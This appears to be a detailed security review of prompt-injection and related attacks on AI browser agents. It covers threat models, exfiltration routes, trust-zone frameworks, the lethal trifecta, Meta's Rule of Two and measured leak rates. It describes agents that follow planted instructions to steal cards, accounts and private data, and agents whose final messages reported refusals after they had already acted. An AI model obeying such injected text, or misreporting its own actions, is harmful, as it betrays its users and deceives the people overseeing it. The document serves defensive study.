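| Shop, banner | 35.4% | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Shop, pop-up | 92.7% | 71.3% | 42.7% |
| Shop, both | 92.2% | 86.5% | 97.4% |

These results come from 2024 models and fairly weak agents, which completed only 12 to 26% of their tasks even without an attack. The results also depended heavily on the setting. The pop-up worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet about twice as often on the forum as in the shop.

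The test made the attacker's job easier in two ways. The framework inserted the adverts itself, so they did not have to pass an advertising company's checks. The pop-up's hidden text also imitated the format in which the test software presented pages to the model, which an ordinary advertiser might not know. The attacks were crude, however, in that the agent never both fell for an attack and finished the user's web task, so many users would have noticed that something had gone wrong. A second model acting as a guard stopped every attack, but by abandoning the task, so someone who wanted only to disrupt the agent could still have done so by buying an advert.

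*AdInject* (2025) assumed an attacker with less knowledge, who could only place an advert and treated the agent as a black box. The attack still succeeded about half the time when the agent's prompt included a defence written specifically against it.

Boisvert and colleagues also compared different attackers in customer-service tests. A dishonest customer got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grant an improper benefit in 2.7% of attempts, while an attacker who controlled a product catalogue obtained a customer's personal details in 39.1%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 29.3% and 34.8%. A developer who tested only for dishonest customers would have found Claude much safer, although it was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o to the catalogue attack. However, the dishonest customer targeted an airline's agent, the catalogue attacker targeted a shop's, and their goals differed, so the attacker's position does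 not fully explain the difference in success rates.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify an attacker's knowledge as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In Chu's definitions, a black-box attacker can observe only a system's inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker also knows the system's architecture, and a white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's weights.

White-box access lets an attacker calculate which changes to a payload make the model more likely to obey it. Anyone can get this access to a model with public weights, but getting it to a closed commercial model would normally require an insider or theft. An attacker can also develop a payload on an open model and try it on a closed one. Li and colleagues expect transferred payloads to work less well on agents, because an agent has many parts that the attacker cannot see.

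An outsider attacking a particular person often has less than black-box knowledge. Job applicants who hide text in their CVs are in this position. Li and colleagues were too, and their attacks required no understanding of machine learning. Their plainest Reddit posts, with no images and little justification, worked best.

An attacker can gain much of the knowledge assumed in a grey-box attack by subscribing to the same product as the victim, without alerting the victim. With an ordinary account, they can send payloads to their own assistant and see which ones it follows, how it reads a page, which tools it has and when it asks for approval. They can also automate the search for a payload that works, and they may be able to extract the system prompt, as Zenity did with Comet.

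Practicing an attack beforehand will not reveal what the victim's assistant has stored in memory, which accounts the victim has connected or what extra filters an employer has added. The provider may also update the model before the attacker uses the payload. During the attack, the attacker may get no feedback unless the assistant sends something back, such as an email or a request to the attacker's server.

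Threat models differ in how much knowledge and control they assume the attacker has. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), the attacker knows the model, the agent's framework, the layout of the service it uses and the defence in place. *SPIDES* and *Untrusted Content Masking* go further and assume that once untrusted text enters the context, the attacker can choose the model's output. Real attackers rarely have that much control, so the assumption would be a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed. It is still useful for designing a defence, because a defence that holds under it does not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

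### What the victim has to do

A zero-click attack requires only that the victim use the assistant normally. A one-click attack requires one further action, such as opening a link or approving a request. In an assisted attack, the victim carries out more of the steps, such as pasting in the payload or installing software.

Under these definitions, a payload in a Reddit post that the user asks the assistant to summarise is zero-click. The attack on Comet was also zero-click, because asking an assistant to handle an invitation is an ordinary request. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant company names in an assistant's memory are one-click.

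Zero-click attacks can still depend on the user's setup. Shapira and colleagues assume that the user leaves the agent unsupervised. One of their attacks switches on the victim's camera or microphone, but it works only if the agent runs as a browser extension and the user has already allowed the relevant site to use those devices.

Agents can also turn a one-click attack into a zero-click one. In consent phishing, a criminal sends the victim to a genuine page that asks them to give an outside application access to their account, and the victim has to click "approve". *The Agent Clicks Approve* describes a version in which the agent clicks instead. The attacker writes text on a page the agent reads during its task, such as a support ticket or a shared document, and the agent approves the application. The attacker needs no access to the user's request, the browser or the network. If the agent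 had to ask its user before approving, the attack would need a click again, although the user might assume the request was part of the task.

### Attackers who already run code in the browser

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, which showed that a malicious extension could take over AI assistants in five products. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, lists them as Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's Chrome extension. This is an assisted attack because the victim must already have installed the malicious extension.

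The assistants accept commands from trusted web pages run by their makers. Chrome allows extensions to alter web traffic, which some use to block adverts. Weizman's extension used this permission to insert code into a trusted page and could then send the assistant any command. Comet also trusted a Perplexity test site with weaker protection, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*. Through that site, Weizman made the agent summarise the last five emails in a test account and send the summary to another address. In Edge, he exploited the moment when the agent switches between its "Think" and "Do" modes, as the Russian magazine Хакер explains in *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaws in their browsers, and Weizman knew of no real attacks.

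He calls the technique "prompt forcing". The attacker delivers instructions as a command from the user instead of hiding them in something the assistant reads. Some researchers would leave such an attacker out of their threat models. *WebMCP-Phalanx* excludes extensions because they run with different privileges from a page's scripts, and *The Agent Clicks Approve* notes that an attacker who controls the browser doesn't need injection. The fake assistants with 900,000 users support that view, since they stole conversations without having to manipulate a model.

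But an extension does not control the whole browser, and BragJack's extension gained new powers. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* explains that code in the Gemini panel could reach local files, the camera and the microphone, which the extension could not reach by itself. Unit 42 had disclosed this Chrome flaw earlier, and Google fixed it in January 2026. The assistant was a confused deputy, as in a prompt injection.

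A browser extension that can run scripts on a chatbot's web page can enter a question and read the answer, because the box where the user types is part of the page. In *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected*, Gispan describes demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini. He writes that any extension could do this without special permissions, but his explanation relies on access to the page's contents, which not every extension has.

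Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, start with an attacker who only owns a website. Modern browsers display each site in a separate process, a protection called site isolation. The attack has three steps:

1. The victim's agent visits the attacker's page, which exploits a memory bug to run code in the process displaying it.
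2. That code forges a message in the format the agent's own prompt panel uses.
3. The background process that runs the agent accepts the message as the user's request and acts on it, on any site the agent can use.

In an ordinary browser, the attacker would need another flaw to get from the first process to other websites, but here the agent gives them that access. Lee and colleagues tested two open-source browsers and seven extensions. Eight of the nine accepted forged prompts, and the ninth could only summarise pages. A related attack on the agents' storage worked on all nine and exposed data such as API keys, email addresses and chat histories.

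Forged prompts could also do more than injected text. In one demonstration with forged prompts, an agent opened a test version of a conference website, downloaded the victim's paper and sent its abstract to the attacker. In the same study, ordinary indirect injections for a single action succeeded up to 89% of the time in one product and 52% in another, but injections for several actions failed. The injections were fairly simple, so a more skilled attacker might narrow the gap between injected text and forged prompts.

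The memory bug is the hardest part for an attacker to obtain. Lee and colleagues used known flaws in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome and many AI browsers are built on. They count an average of at least one flaw every two months that would let an attacker run code in the process displaying a page. Chrome users who update promptly are exposed to each flaw only briefly. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that many AI browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches, which gives attackers longer to use flaws that are already public.

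Whether these attacks count as prompt injection depends on where the fault lies. A model that could always tell its user's words from everyone else's would ignore the payload in the Comet invitation, but it would still obey BragJack and the forged messages, because the browser presents them as the user's own commands. The latter two attacks belong in a browser agent's threat model, under a separate heading from prompt injection. The fix is for the browser to check who sent a command, and a model's score on injection tests doesn't measure whether the browser does that.

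A change in a browser's design can let a much weaker attacker carry out the same attack. After Lee and colleagues reported their findings, the makers of the BrowserOS browser moved the handling of prompts to a small server on the user's computer. The researchers found that an ordinary web page could send forged prompts to that server without exploiting a memory bug, so an attacker needed only a website that the victim would visit.

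## What is at risk: secrets, access rights and the power to act

The assets an attacker can reach through an assistant fall into four classes.

| Asset | Examples | What the attacker gains | What the victim can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Passwords, one-time codes, private messages, conversation history, system prompts | A copy of the information | Change a password, but not take back a private message |
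| Access rights | Logged-in sessions, access tokens, connected accounts | Use of an account without its password | End the session or cancel the token |
| Power to act | Sending, buying, deleting, running code | An action in the victim's name | Sometimes reverse it, with a refund or a backup |
| Truth of what the user is told | Answers, summaries, the agent's account of its own work | A false belief, and any decision based on it | Correct it, after noticing it |

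A website recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. A browser agent can therefore read its user's mail without knowing the password. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can take over an account through such an agent. The attacker can make the agent extract a password that the browser has filled into a form, or make it use an open session to start a password reset and send the recovery details to the attacker. Hiding passwords from the model would stop only the first attack.

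A login usually brings both access and the power to act, but a threat model should list them separately. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. In most online shops, a user who lets an agent check an order also makes it able to place one.

An agent's access to a secret may change from one moment to the next. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes how autofill works. The password manager detects a login form, offers the passwords saved for that domain and writes the user's choice into the page. The password is then part of the page's content, where a script or an agent may be able to read it. *LoginTrap* (2026) examines an earlier step, in which an attacker's page makes logging in look necessary for a harmless task. The agent then decides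 to start the login process before anyone has filled in a password.

An attacker can also use one asset to get another. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The power to forward mail would give the attacker a secret that opens another account, and the deletion would keep the user from finding out. An inventory of assets at risk should therefore include every account whose password someone could reset through the mailbox.

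### Whatever a tool can fetch

Designers can miss assets if they consider only the data a task needs. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated versions of more than 50 services, built so that researchers can attack agents safely. In the browser test, which used an online shop with about 90,000 products, the agent had 27 browser tools, including some for managing saved passwords and payment cards.

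In one case, a user asked an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro which reviewers of a product had mentioned fingerprint resistance. The attacker had planted instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools, which a model reads to learn what each tool does. The agent opened the user's account page, retrieved the saved card through the autofill tool and emailed the card number and billing address to the attacker before answering the user's question.

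The agent needed neither a card nor an email to answer that question. But it could fetch the card at any time, so the card was at risk during every task, even those unrelated to payment. The user had no obvious reason to be suspicious, because the agent did what they had asked.

In the browser test's data-theft cases, indirect attacks of this kind succeeded 80% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. With OpenAI's own agent software, the rates were 40% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for GPT-5.4. None succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, so this result means that those attacks did not transfer to Claude. Attacks refined against Claude might succeed. The attacker in the card case also had the strong position of a tool supplier. Instructions planted in product reviews, which any customer could write, were notably less effective.

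Removing the autofill tool would have protected the card but made the agent less useful, because some of the ordinary tasks in the same test required it to log in with saved credentials and look up past orders. GPT models rarely used autofill to log in, and they failed those tasks unless the user was already logged in.

### Four trust zones and four ways to cross them

An attacker needs a route from the text they control to the asset they want. Lecture slides from UT Austin, crediting OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), describe every attack as a source paired with a sink. The source is something an attacker can influence, such as an email, and the sink is a function that can disclose or change something, such as a network connection.

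Trail of Bits published a more detailed map of browser agents in January 2026. It has four trust zones, meaning parts of the system whose data should not pass to another part without a check:

- The chat context holds the conversation history, the agent's local state and the software that runs it on the user's side.
- Third-party servers run the language model, if another company provides it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
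- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and files.

Every tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four violation classes:

- INJECTION brings untrusted data from the external network into the chat context, for example when the agent reads a web page or a PDF.
- CTX_IN, short for "context in", brings sensitive data from a website into the chat context. If another company runs the model, the data continues to that company's servers.
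- REV_CTX_IN, or "reverse context in", uses data from the chat context to change something in the browsing zone, for example by logging the user in or adding to the browsing history.
- CTX_OUT, or "context out", puts data from the chat context into a request to the outside, where an attacker may see it.

Agents also make these movements in ordinary work. For example, an agent that checks a delivery date must load the shop's page using the user's login, which brings private data into the chat. The worst results come from combining several classes.

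| Combination | Result | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | False answer | The agent said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Leaked chat | The agent sent the user's name to an outside server |
| INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Cross-site theft | The agent fetched data from a service where the user was logged in, then sent it out |
| INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Login to an attacker's account | The agent opened a login link while summarising a page |

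The attacker could produce the false answer just by getting the agent to read a file. In another version, the agent recommended a company that does not exist. The payload also made the agent describe the file as something harmless if the user asked for a summary, so a user who checked the source through the agent would not have found out that the answer was false.

The chat leaked only after the agent took one more step, which was to build a web address containing the user's name and open it. Whoever runs a server can read the addresses that visitors request. The loss could be small, because a conversation may hold nothing sensitive.

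Cross-site theft also puts the user's accounts at risk. Browser agents reuse the user's cookies automatically, so their requests to a service look like ordinary visits from the customer. The same-origin policy does not prevent this theft, because the agent's context combines content from the site with the injected prompt and the site with the user's account.

The login attack works in the opposite direction, by logging the user in to the attacker's account. The attacker's page contained a link of the kind that services email to customers, which logs in anyone who opens it. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link, and the user was logged in without knowing it. Anything they typed or uploaded there, believing the account was their own, would go to the attacker, even though no private data passed through the agent.

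Trail of Bits also stole contact names and message snippets from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message. The attack started when the owner asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message. The payload and the private data were on the same website, so a barrier between websites would not have separated them.

An earlier audit by the same firm, Trail of Bits, shows why the extra zones are useful. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes work that Perplexity commissioned before it launched the browser. In April 2025, the auditors produced several exploits that copied a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page. Their map had two primary zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. That was enough to find the exploits, but the map had no boundary between Gmail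 and the attacker's page. The newer map represents the same theft as a sequence of INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT, and a designer could try to interrupt it at any of the three.

The newer map has no separate zone for files on the user's computer, and an unauthorised purchase fits only loosely under REV_CTX_IN. Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it attacked, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell how many products had each weakness.

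### The lethal trifecta

Willison reduced data theft to three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. His argument also depends on a claim about language models. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The agent can read the user's private data.
2. Text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
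3. The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can read it.
4. The model cannot reliably ignore instructions in the material it reads.
5. Therefore an attacker can make the agent collect private data and send it to them.

Since nobody knows how to make the fourth premise false, Willison advises users to make one of the first three false. A single tool can make all three true, as the connector did in the attack on private GitHub repositories. All three were also true in EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot send out files.

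More assistants have access to private data than it may seem. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, work out the user's city from the personalised results and send the city to an outside server. The agent didn't need a file or account containing the user's location. The conversation may also contain private data, so an agent with no connected accounts can still expose data worth stealing.

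A designer who wants to make the second premise false has to know which text an attacker could have influenced. That is harder than checking where each document came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a paper presenting a tool for auditing agents, observes that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, and may use the result in a later step or session. A note in the agent's own words can therefore contain an attacker's instruction, and a filter that looks for the original wording would miss it.

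### Counting the ways out

Willison would usually target the third premise, that an agent can send data out, because blocking this reduces the agent's usefulness least. But he also calls the ways to send data out almost limitless. An agent can call a web service, load an image or give the user a link to click.

The table gives six examples of functions that leaked data. The first two come from Trail of Bits' tests, and Willison describes the others in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

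| Function | Why it looked safe | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| Address lookup | The agent could contact only approved domains | The agent asked for a non-existent site under an approved domain, and the name it asked for contained the data |
| Google search | Queries go to Google, not to the attacker | The query included rare terms that a website's owner can monitor |
| Search in Notion, a workspace app | It was a search function | It also accepted full web addresses, including the attacker's |
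| File upload in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent | Only listed domains were open | Anthropic's own service was on the list, and the files went to the attacker's account there |
| Email in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | The agent could write freely only to its own user | Images in the message contacted an outside server when the user opened it |
| Page fetching in Claude | The agent could not compose its own addresses | The agent followed links on the attacker's site, and its choice of links spelled out the data |

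In the last of these, Ayush Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had already blocked the obvious method, in which an agent adds data to a web address and opens it. But even an agent's choice between two permitted links gives the site's operator some information. Anthropic has since stopped the fetching tool from following links in the pages it retrieves.

These cases count against any defence that only blocks a list of known routes for data to leave, since a designer cannot show that the list is complete. They are weaker evidence against restricting outbound traffic in general. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts it broadly. The setting limits browsing to cached copies of pages, so that reading a page sends no request to its owner. It also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads, which shows how many features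 could let data out. OpenAI still does not guarantee that data cannot escape, partly because connected apps can remain available.

### Can a better model break the argument?

Anthropic has challenged the fourth premise. According to Willison, it reported tests of its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026. The agent ran in "auto mode", where software decides which actions to approve. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 attack attempts against three Claude models across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. An Anthropic engineer wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

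If the attempts were independent, 720 failures would rule out a success rate much above 0.4% with 95% confidence. They probably were not independent, because they covered only 72 scenarios. The effective sample could be closer to 72, which would rule out only rates above about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions include installing a package that turns out to be malicious, since installing packages is a normal part of the work.

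The result does weaken the word "easily" in Willison's original claim that an attacker could easily trick any agent with all three features. An attacker now has to find a method that works on a particular model, and some models resist far better than others. Theft is still possible, because it requires only that the model sometimes fails.

### Harms that need no way out

An attacker can do damage without receiving any data. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on what they call browser integrity, such as deleting saved passwords or browsing history. Indirect attacks on browser integrity succeeded 87.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 20% for data theft. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 25% for browser integrity and 80% for data theft. The percentages suggest only eight to ten cases in each category, so the exact figures matter little. Even so, a developer who tested only for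 data theft would have thought GPT-5.4 much safer than it was.

Trail of Bits' false answer and its login attack also fall outside the trifecta. In the login attack, the agent doesn't need access to private data because the user hands the data over later.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts that the trifecta covers only data theft and that other risks can be worse. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that any injection that causes real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not supposed to have. This covers deletion by an agent with no permission to delete, but not false answers. It also misses the shopping agent that buys the wrong watch, because it was allowed to buy one.

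### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to include actions. Its name and form come partly from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers working on the browser. That guideline warns against combining untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and a programming language that permits memory errors. Meta's version allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

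- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or an account setting. If a task requires all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and its actions need human approval or another reliable check.

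Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker could trick into forwarding the contents of an inbox. The designer can remove [A] by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove [B] by running it in a test environment with no real mail. To remove [C], the designer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. The first option still depends on choosing the right senders, because an attacker might control a friend's account.

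The table compares what the two frameworks cover.

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of private email | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of the user's files | No | Yes |
| Phishing messages to the user's friends | No | Yes |
| Login to an attacker's account | No | Yes, if the user's browser counts as a sensitive system |
| Spam on a public site from a logged-out agent | No | No |
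| False answer | No | No |

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of [A] and [C] as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only systems that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

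The reply relies mainly on [B] to answer the objection. Before applying the rule, a designer has to decide which systems matter, and a system may seem unimportant until an attacker finds a use for it. Ayzenberg's test also covers only harm to the agent's user. The rule would allow a logged-out agent to post spam on a forum, even though this harms the forum's readers.

Because the rule applies only within a single session, it also doesn't prevent the attack through memory that Chang and colleagues describe. An agent could read web pages and save a note in one session, using [A] and [C], then read the note while working in the user's mailbox in another, using [B] and [C]. Each session would obey the rule. Within a session, Meta allows an agent that has been on the open internet to switch to internal systems only if it loses the ability to communicate. Applying the same caution across sessions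 would mean treating saved notes as untrustworthy input.

Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's answers, which Meta treats as a less serious consequence of prompt injection. That is reasonable for a wrong fact about the moon, but if an assistant gives its user a fraudster's bank details for a genuine invoice, the user may make the payment themselves. The loss is then the same as if the assistant had been able to send the money itself.

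The rule's exception for human approval also depends on the user knowing what the agent is doing. Chen and colleagues found that in many of the successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in the browser test, the agent's final message contained a refusal even though the agent had already carried out the harmful action. Users may also approve a harmful action when it is plainly described. In the Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and the experimenters replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

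## Browser agents

A stranger's comment on a web page can influence a browser agent that is logged in to its user's accounts. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on how users approve agents' actions, calls such an agent a textbook confused deputy. The agent holds the user's cookies, sessions and stored passwords, and untrusted pages can lead it to use them against the user. The table lists answers to the seven threat-model questions for an agent that can read pages, click and type.

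| Question | Answer for a browser agent |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Anyone whose text or images appear on a page the agent visits |
| What access do they have? | A comment, an advert or a whole page, but no code in the browser and no login to the user's accounts |
| What do they know? | Often which products people use, rarely the user's task |
| What do they want? | Data from other sites, an action on those sites, or a different result for the task |
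| Which assets are in reach? | Every logged-in account, text typed into pages, and the agent's conversation and memory |
| Whom does the system trust? | The user, the browser's maker and the sites that hold the user's accounts |
| What must the victim do? | Give the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a page |

*The Verifiable Action Card* points out that the attacker may also have written the labels on the page's buttons, so a safety check cannot rely on a label to show what a button does. *SPIDES* excludes attacks on the browser or the website itself and assumes that both have effective defences. Under that assumption, the remaining attacks work even though the browser and honest websites behave as designed.

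### What the same-origin policy does

People often visit pages with hostile content and come to no harm. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) credits the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the user's computer, and the same-origin policy, which keeps websites away from each other. Browsers have had the policy since 1995, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. Roesner recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a person to an attack.

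*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the scheme (http or https), host name and port number of a web address. Two pages on www.example.com share an origin if their schemes and ports match, but https://www.example.com has a different origin from both https://example.com and http://www.example.com. The browser lets a script on one page read another page's data only if the two pages have the same origin, even when one page displays the other inside an iframe.

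The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can choose to copy an account number from a bank's page and paste it into a form on another site. A browser agent is software, like a script, but it can have nearly the same freedom as the user. It may read the bank's page and a stranger's page in the same conversation, then type into either.

### When the policy depends on the model

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in some products the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The argument has five premises:

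1. The browser stops scripts on one site from reading or changing another site's content.
2. The agent can read content from several sites, as the logged-in user sees it.
3. The agent can type into a page or open an address, which can send information to whoever runs the site.
4. A successful injection lets an attacker direct both the reading and the sending.
5. Nothing outside the model reliably stops the agent from carrying information between sites.
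6. Therefore an attacker who gets an injection past the model can also get past the same-origin policy.

In one example, an attacker's page contains an iframe showing a page from the user's bank. When the user asks for a summary, the injection makes the agent include the bank page's content and type the summary into a form that automatically submits it to the attacker. In Trail of Bits' terms, this attack combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT.

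The bank could prevent this version by refusing to appear inside other sites' pages, as many sensitive sites do. Browsers also restrict the cookies that embedded pages receive. But an embedded page can also be used to attack the page that contains it. An advert in a webmail page could carry the injection and take content from the surrounding mail, and the mail provider's refusal to be embedded elsewhere would not prevent this.

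The first premise describes ordinary browser behaviour. The second and third vary between products, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them. They did not try to develop sophisticated injections because other researchers had already demonstrated successful ones against such browsers. The fifth premise is harder to check from outside, because an agent that declines to move data might be unable to move it or might only have learned to refuse. Some products also ask the user before acting, but the paper cites earlier research showing that people overlook warnings and become less careful when they see many of them.

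The browser's own check is deterministic, but a model may ignore a payload on one visit and follow it on the next. If an injection worked on 1% of visits and 10,000 agents each visited the page once, about 100 users would lose data.

### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode. They built pages about a fictional Alice and gave each page a different fact. The main page might mention that she likes cats, while an iframe from another site mentioned horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the iframe.

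A "yes" in the table means the agent did the action at least once, and a "no" means it still had not done it after at least three repeat attempts in new chats. A "no" is less certain than a "yes" because a better-worded request might have changed the result.

| Product | Reads iframes from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads text the user has typed | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
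| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, even hidden passwords | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, even hidden passwords | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Yes | Asks to enter Agent Mode |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
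| Brave's Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Every agent could see pages as the logged-in user saw them. Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet could also read iframes from other sites and type into pages, so they met the preconditions for moving data between sites. Edge read every open tab without asking but could not type into any of them. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its agent only the text of the main page, without iframes, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. The software enforced this limit rather than relying on the model to refuse.

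Unlike the other agents, Claude for Chrome could run JavaScript on any page and inside iframes from other sites. The researchers attribute this to its design as a browser extension with access to all websites. An attacker who controlled it could therefore run code on another site, which the same-origin policy is meant to prevent.

These products change quickly. Google added Auto Browse during the experiments, and Chrome's entry for typing changed from no to yes. Edge's row may also be out of date, because its assistant had a "Do" mode by September 2026, when Weizman published his attack on it.

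### One demonstration and three sets of preconditions

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft from start to finish on Atlas in Agent Mode. The agent read an iframe from another site and typed a summary into the attacker's page, which sent it to a server. They also carried out the reverse attack, in which the iframe took content from the page around it.

The researchers describe the injection as simplified. In an earlier test, they had asked each agent to carry out whatever actions a page specified. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused, even though the request came from the user. The demonstration is good evidence that Atlas had no barrier between the two sites, but much weaker evidence of how often Atlas would follow a hidden instruction during an ordinary task.

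For the other three products, the researchers showed only that the preconditions existed. In a related test, an iframe from one site contained instructions to change the page around it, and Claude for Chrome changed the page using JavaScript. But the user had to confirm the action first, and the researchers did not have a working injection. The same method could in principle let one site submit a form on another in the user's name.

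The experiments also showed that sites can influence each other through the agent's memory. When Comet was asked late in the experiments what Alice liked, it listed animals from several pages and past chats. A phishing site could exploit this by publishing a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the site as fraudulent at the time, but later repeat the number without its source. The agent only has to read the page once and remember it, so the attack requires no injection.

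The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research through gifts.

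OpenAI fairly criticizes the injection, but the paper's claim is about what happens after an injection succeeds. The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On a page for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner more mildly advise users to proceed with caution, and they warn particularly against Claude for Chrome.

### How often data crosses between sites

Many tests of browser agents cannot detect this problem. *SPIDES* notes that WASP, a widely used test of injection against web agents, keeps each ordinary task on a single website. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test designed to measure movement between sites.

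In each run, the user first had the agent do a task involving private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. The agent then moved to a page containing an injection. The attacker wanted the agent to write the private information on that second page, where the attacker or the public could read it. The agent did not need to return to the first page, because the information was still in its interaction history.

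The researchers paired ten kinds of private page with five destinations, making 50 combinations. The destinations imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. On Google Forms, the attacker could own the entire form, while on a site such as Reddit they could only post. The researchers tested Comet and Atlas by hand, three times per combination, using injections written by people. Their results for three pairings of browser and model add up to these totals.

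| Browser and model | Leaks to Google Forms | Leaks to the other four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 64 of 120 |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 70 of 120 |
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 70 of 120 |

The columns may differ because the attacker has more control over a form than over a Reddit thread. Forms also exist to collect information, so a request for personal details may seem more normal in a form.

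In Wang and colleagues' tests, Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs while its user was asking for something harmless. This supplies some of the evidence missing from Roesner and Kohlbrenner's demonstration. Wang and colleagues counted a run as a leak only if the text written to the page exactly matched the target, so the 99 runs exclude partial leaks.

The test gives the attacker an advantage because the researchers wrote each injection to request the information used in the user's earlier task. A real attacker would seldom know what that task was, such as renewing a prescription. They could instead request any personal information in the conversation, but the test does not measure how well a general request works. Most of the pages were also synthetic, although one browser, BrowserOS, leaked data at high rates on saved copies of real pages too.

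An attacker who keeps revising an injection can succeed much more often. With GPT-5.4 running BrowserOS, handwritten injections caused the agent to move pharmacy data to Reddit in 5% of runs. The rate rose to 31% when a second model repeatedly revised the injections after seeing the results.

### Leaks without an attacker's instructions

Wang and colleagues also found leaks without any injection. They placed a private page inside an iframe on another site, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box. The agent included the private content every time, with all three models tested. When the agent visited the two as separate pages, one after the other, it leaked private content only when there was an injection.

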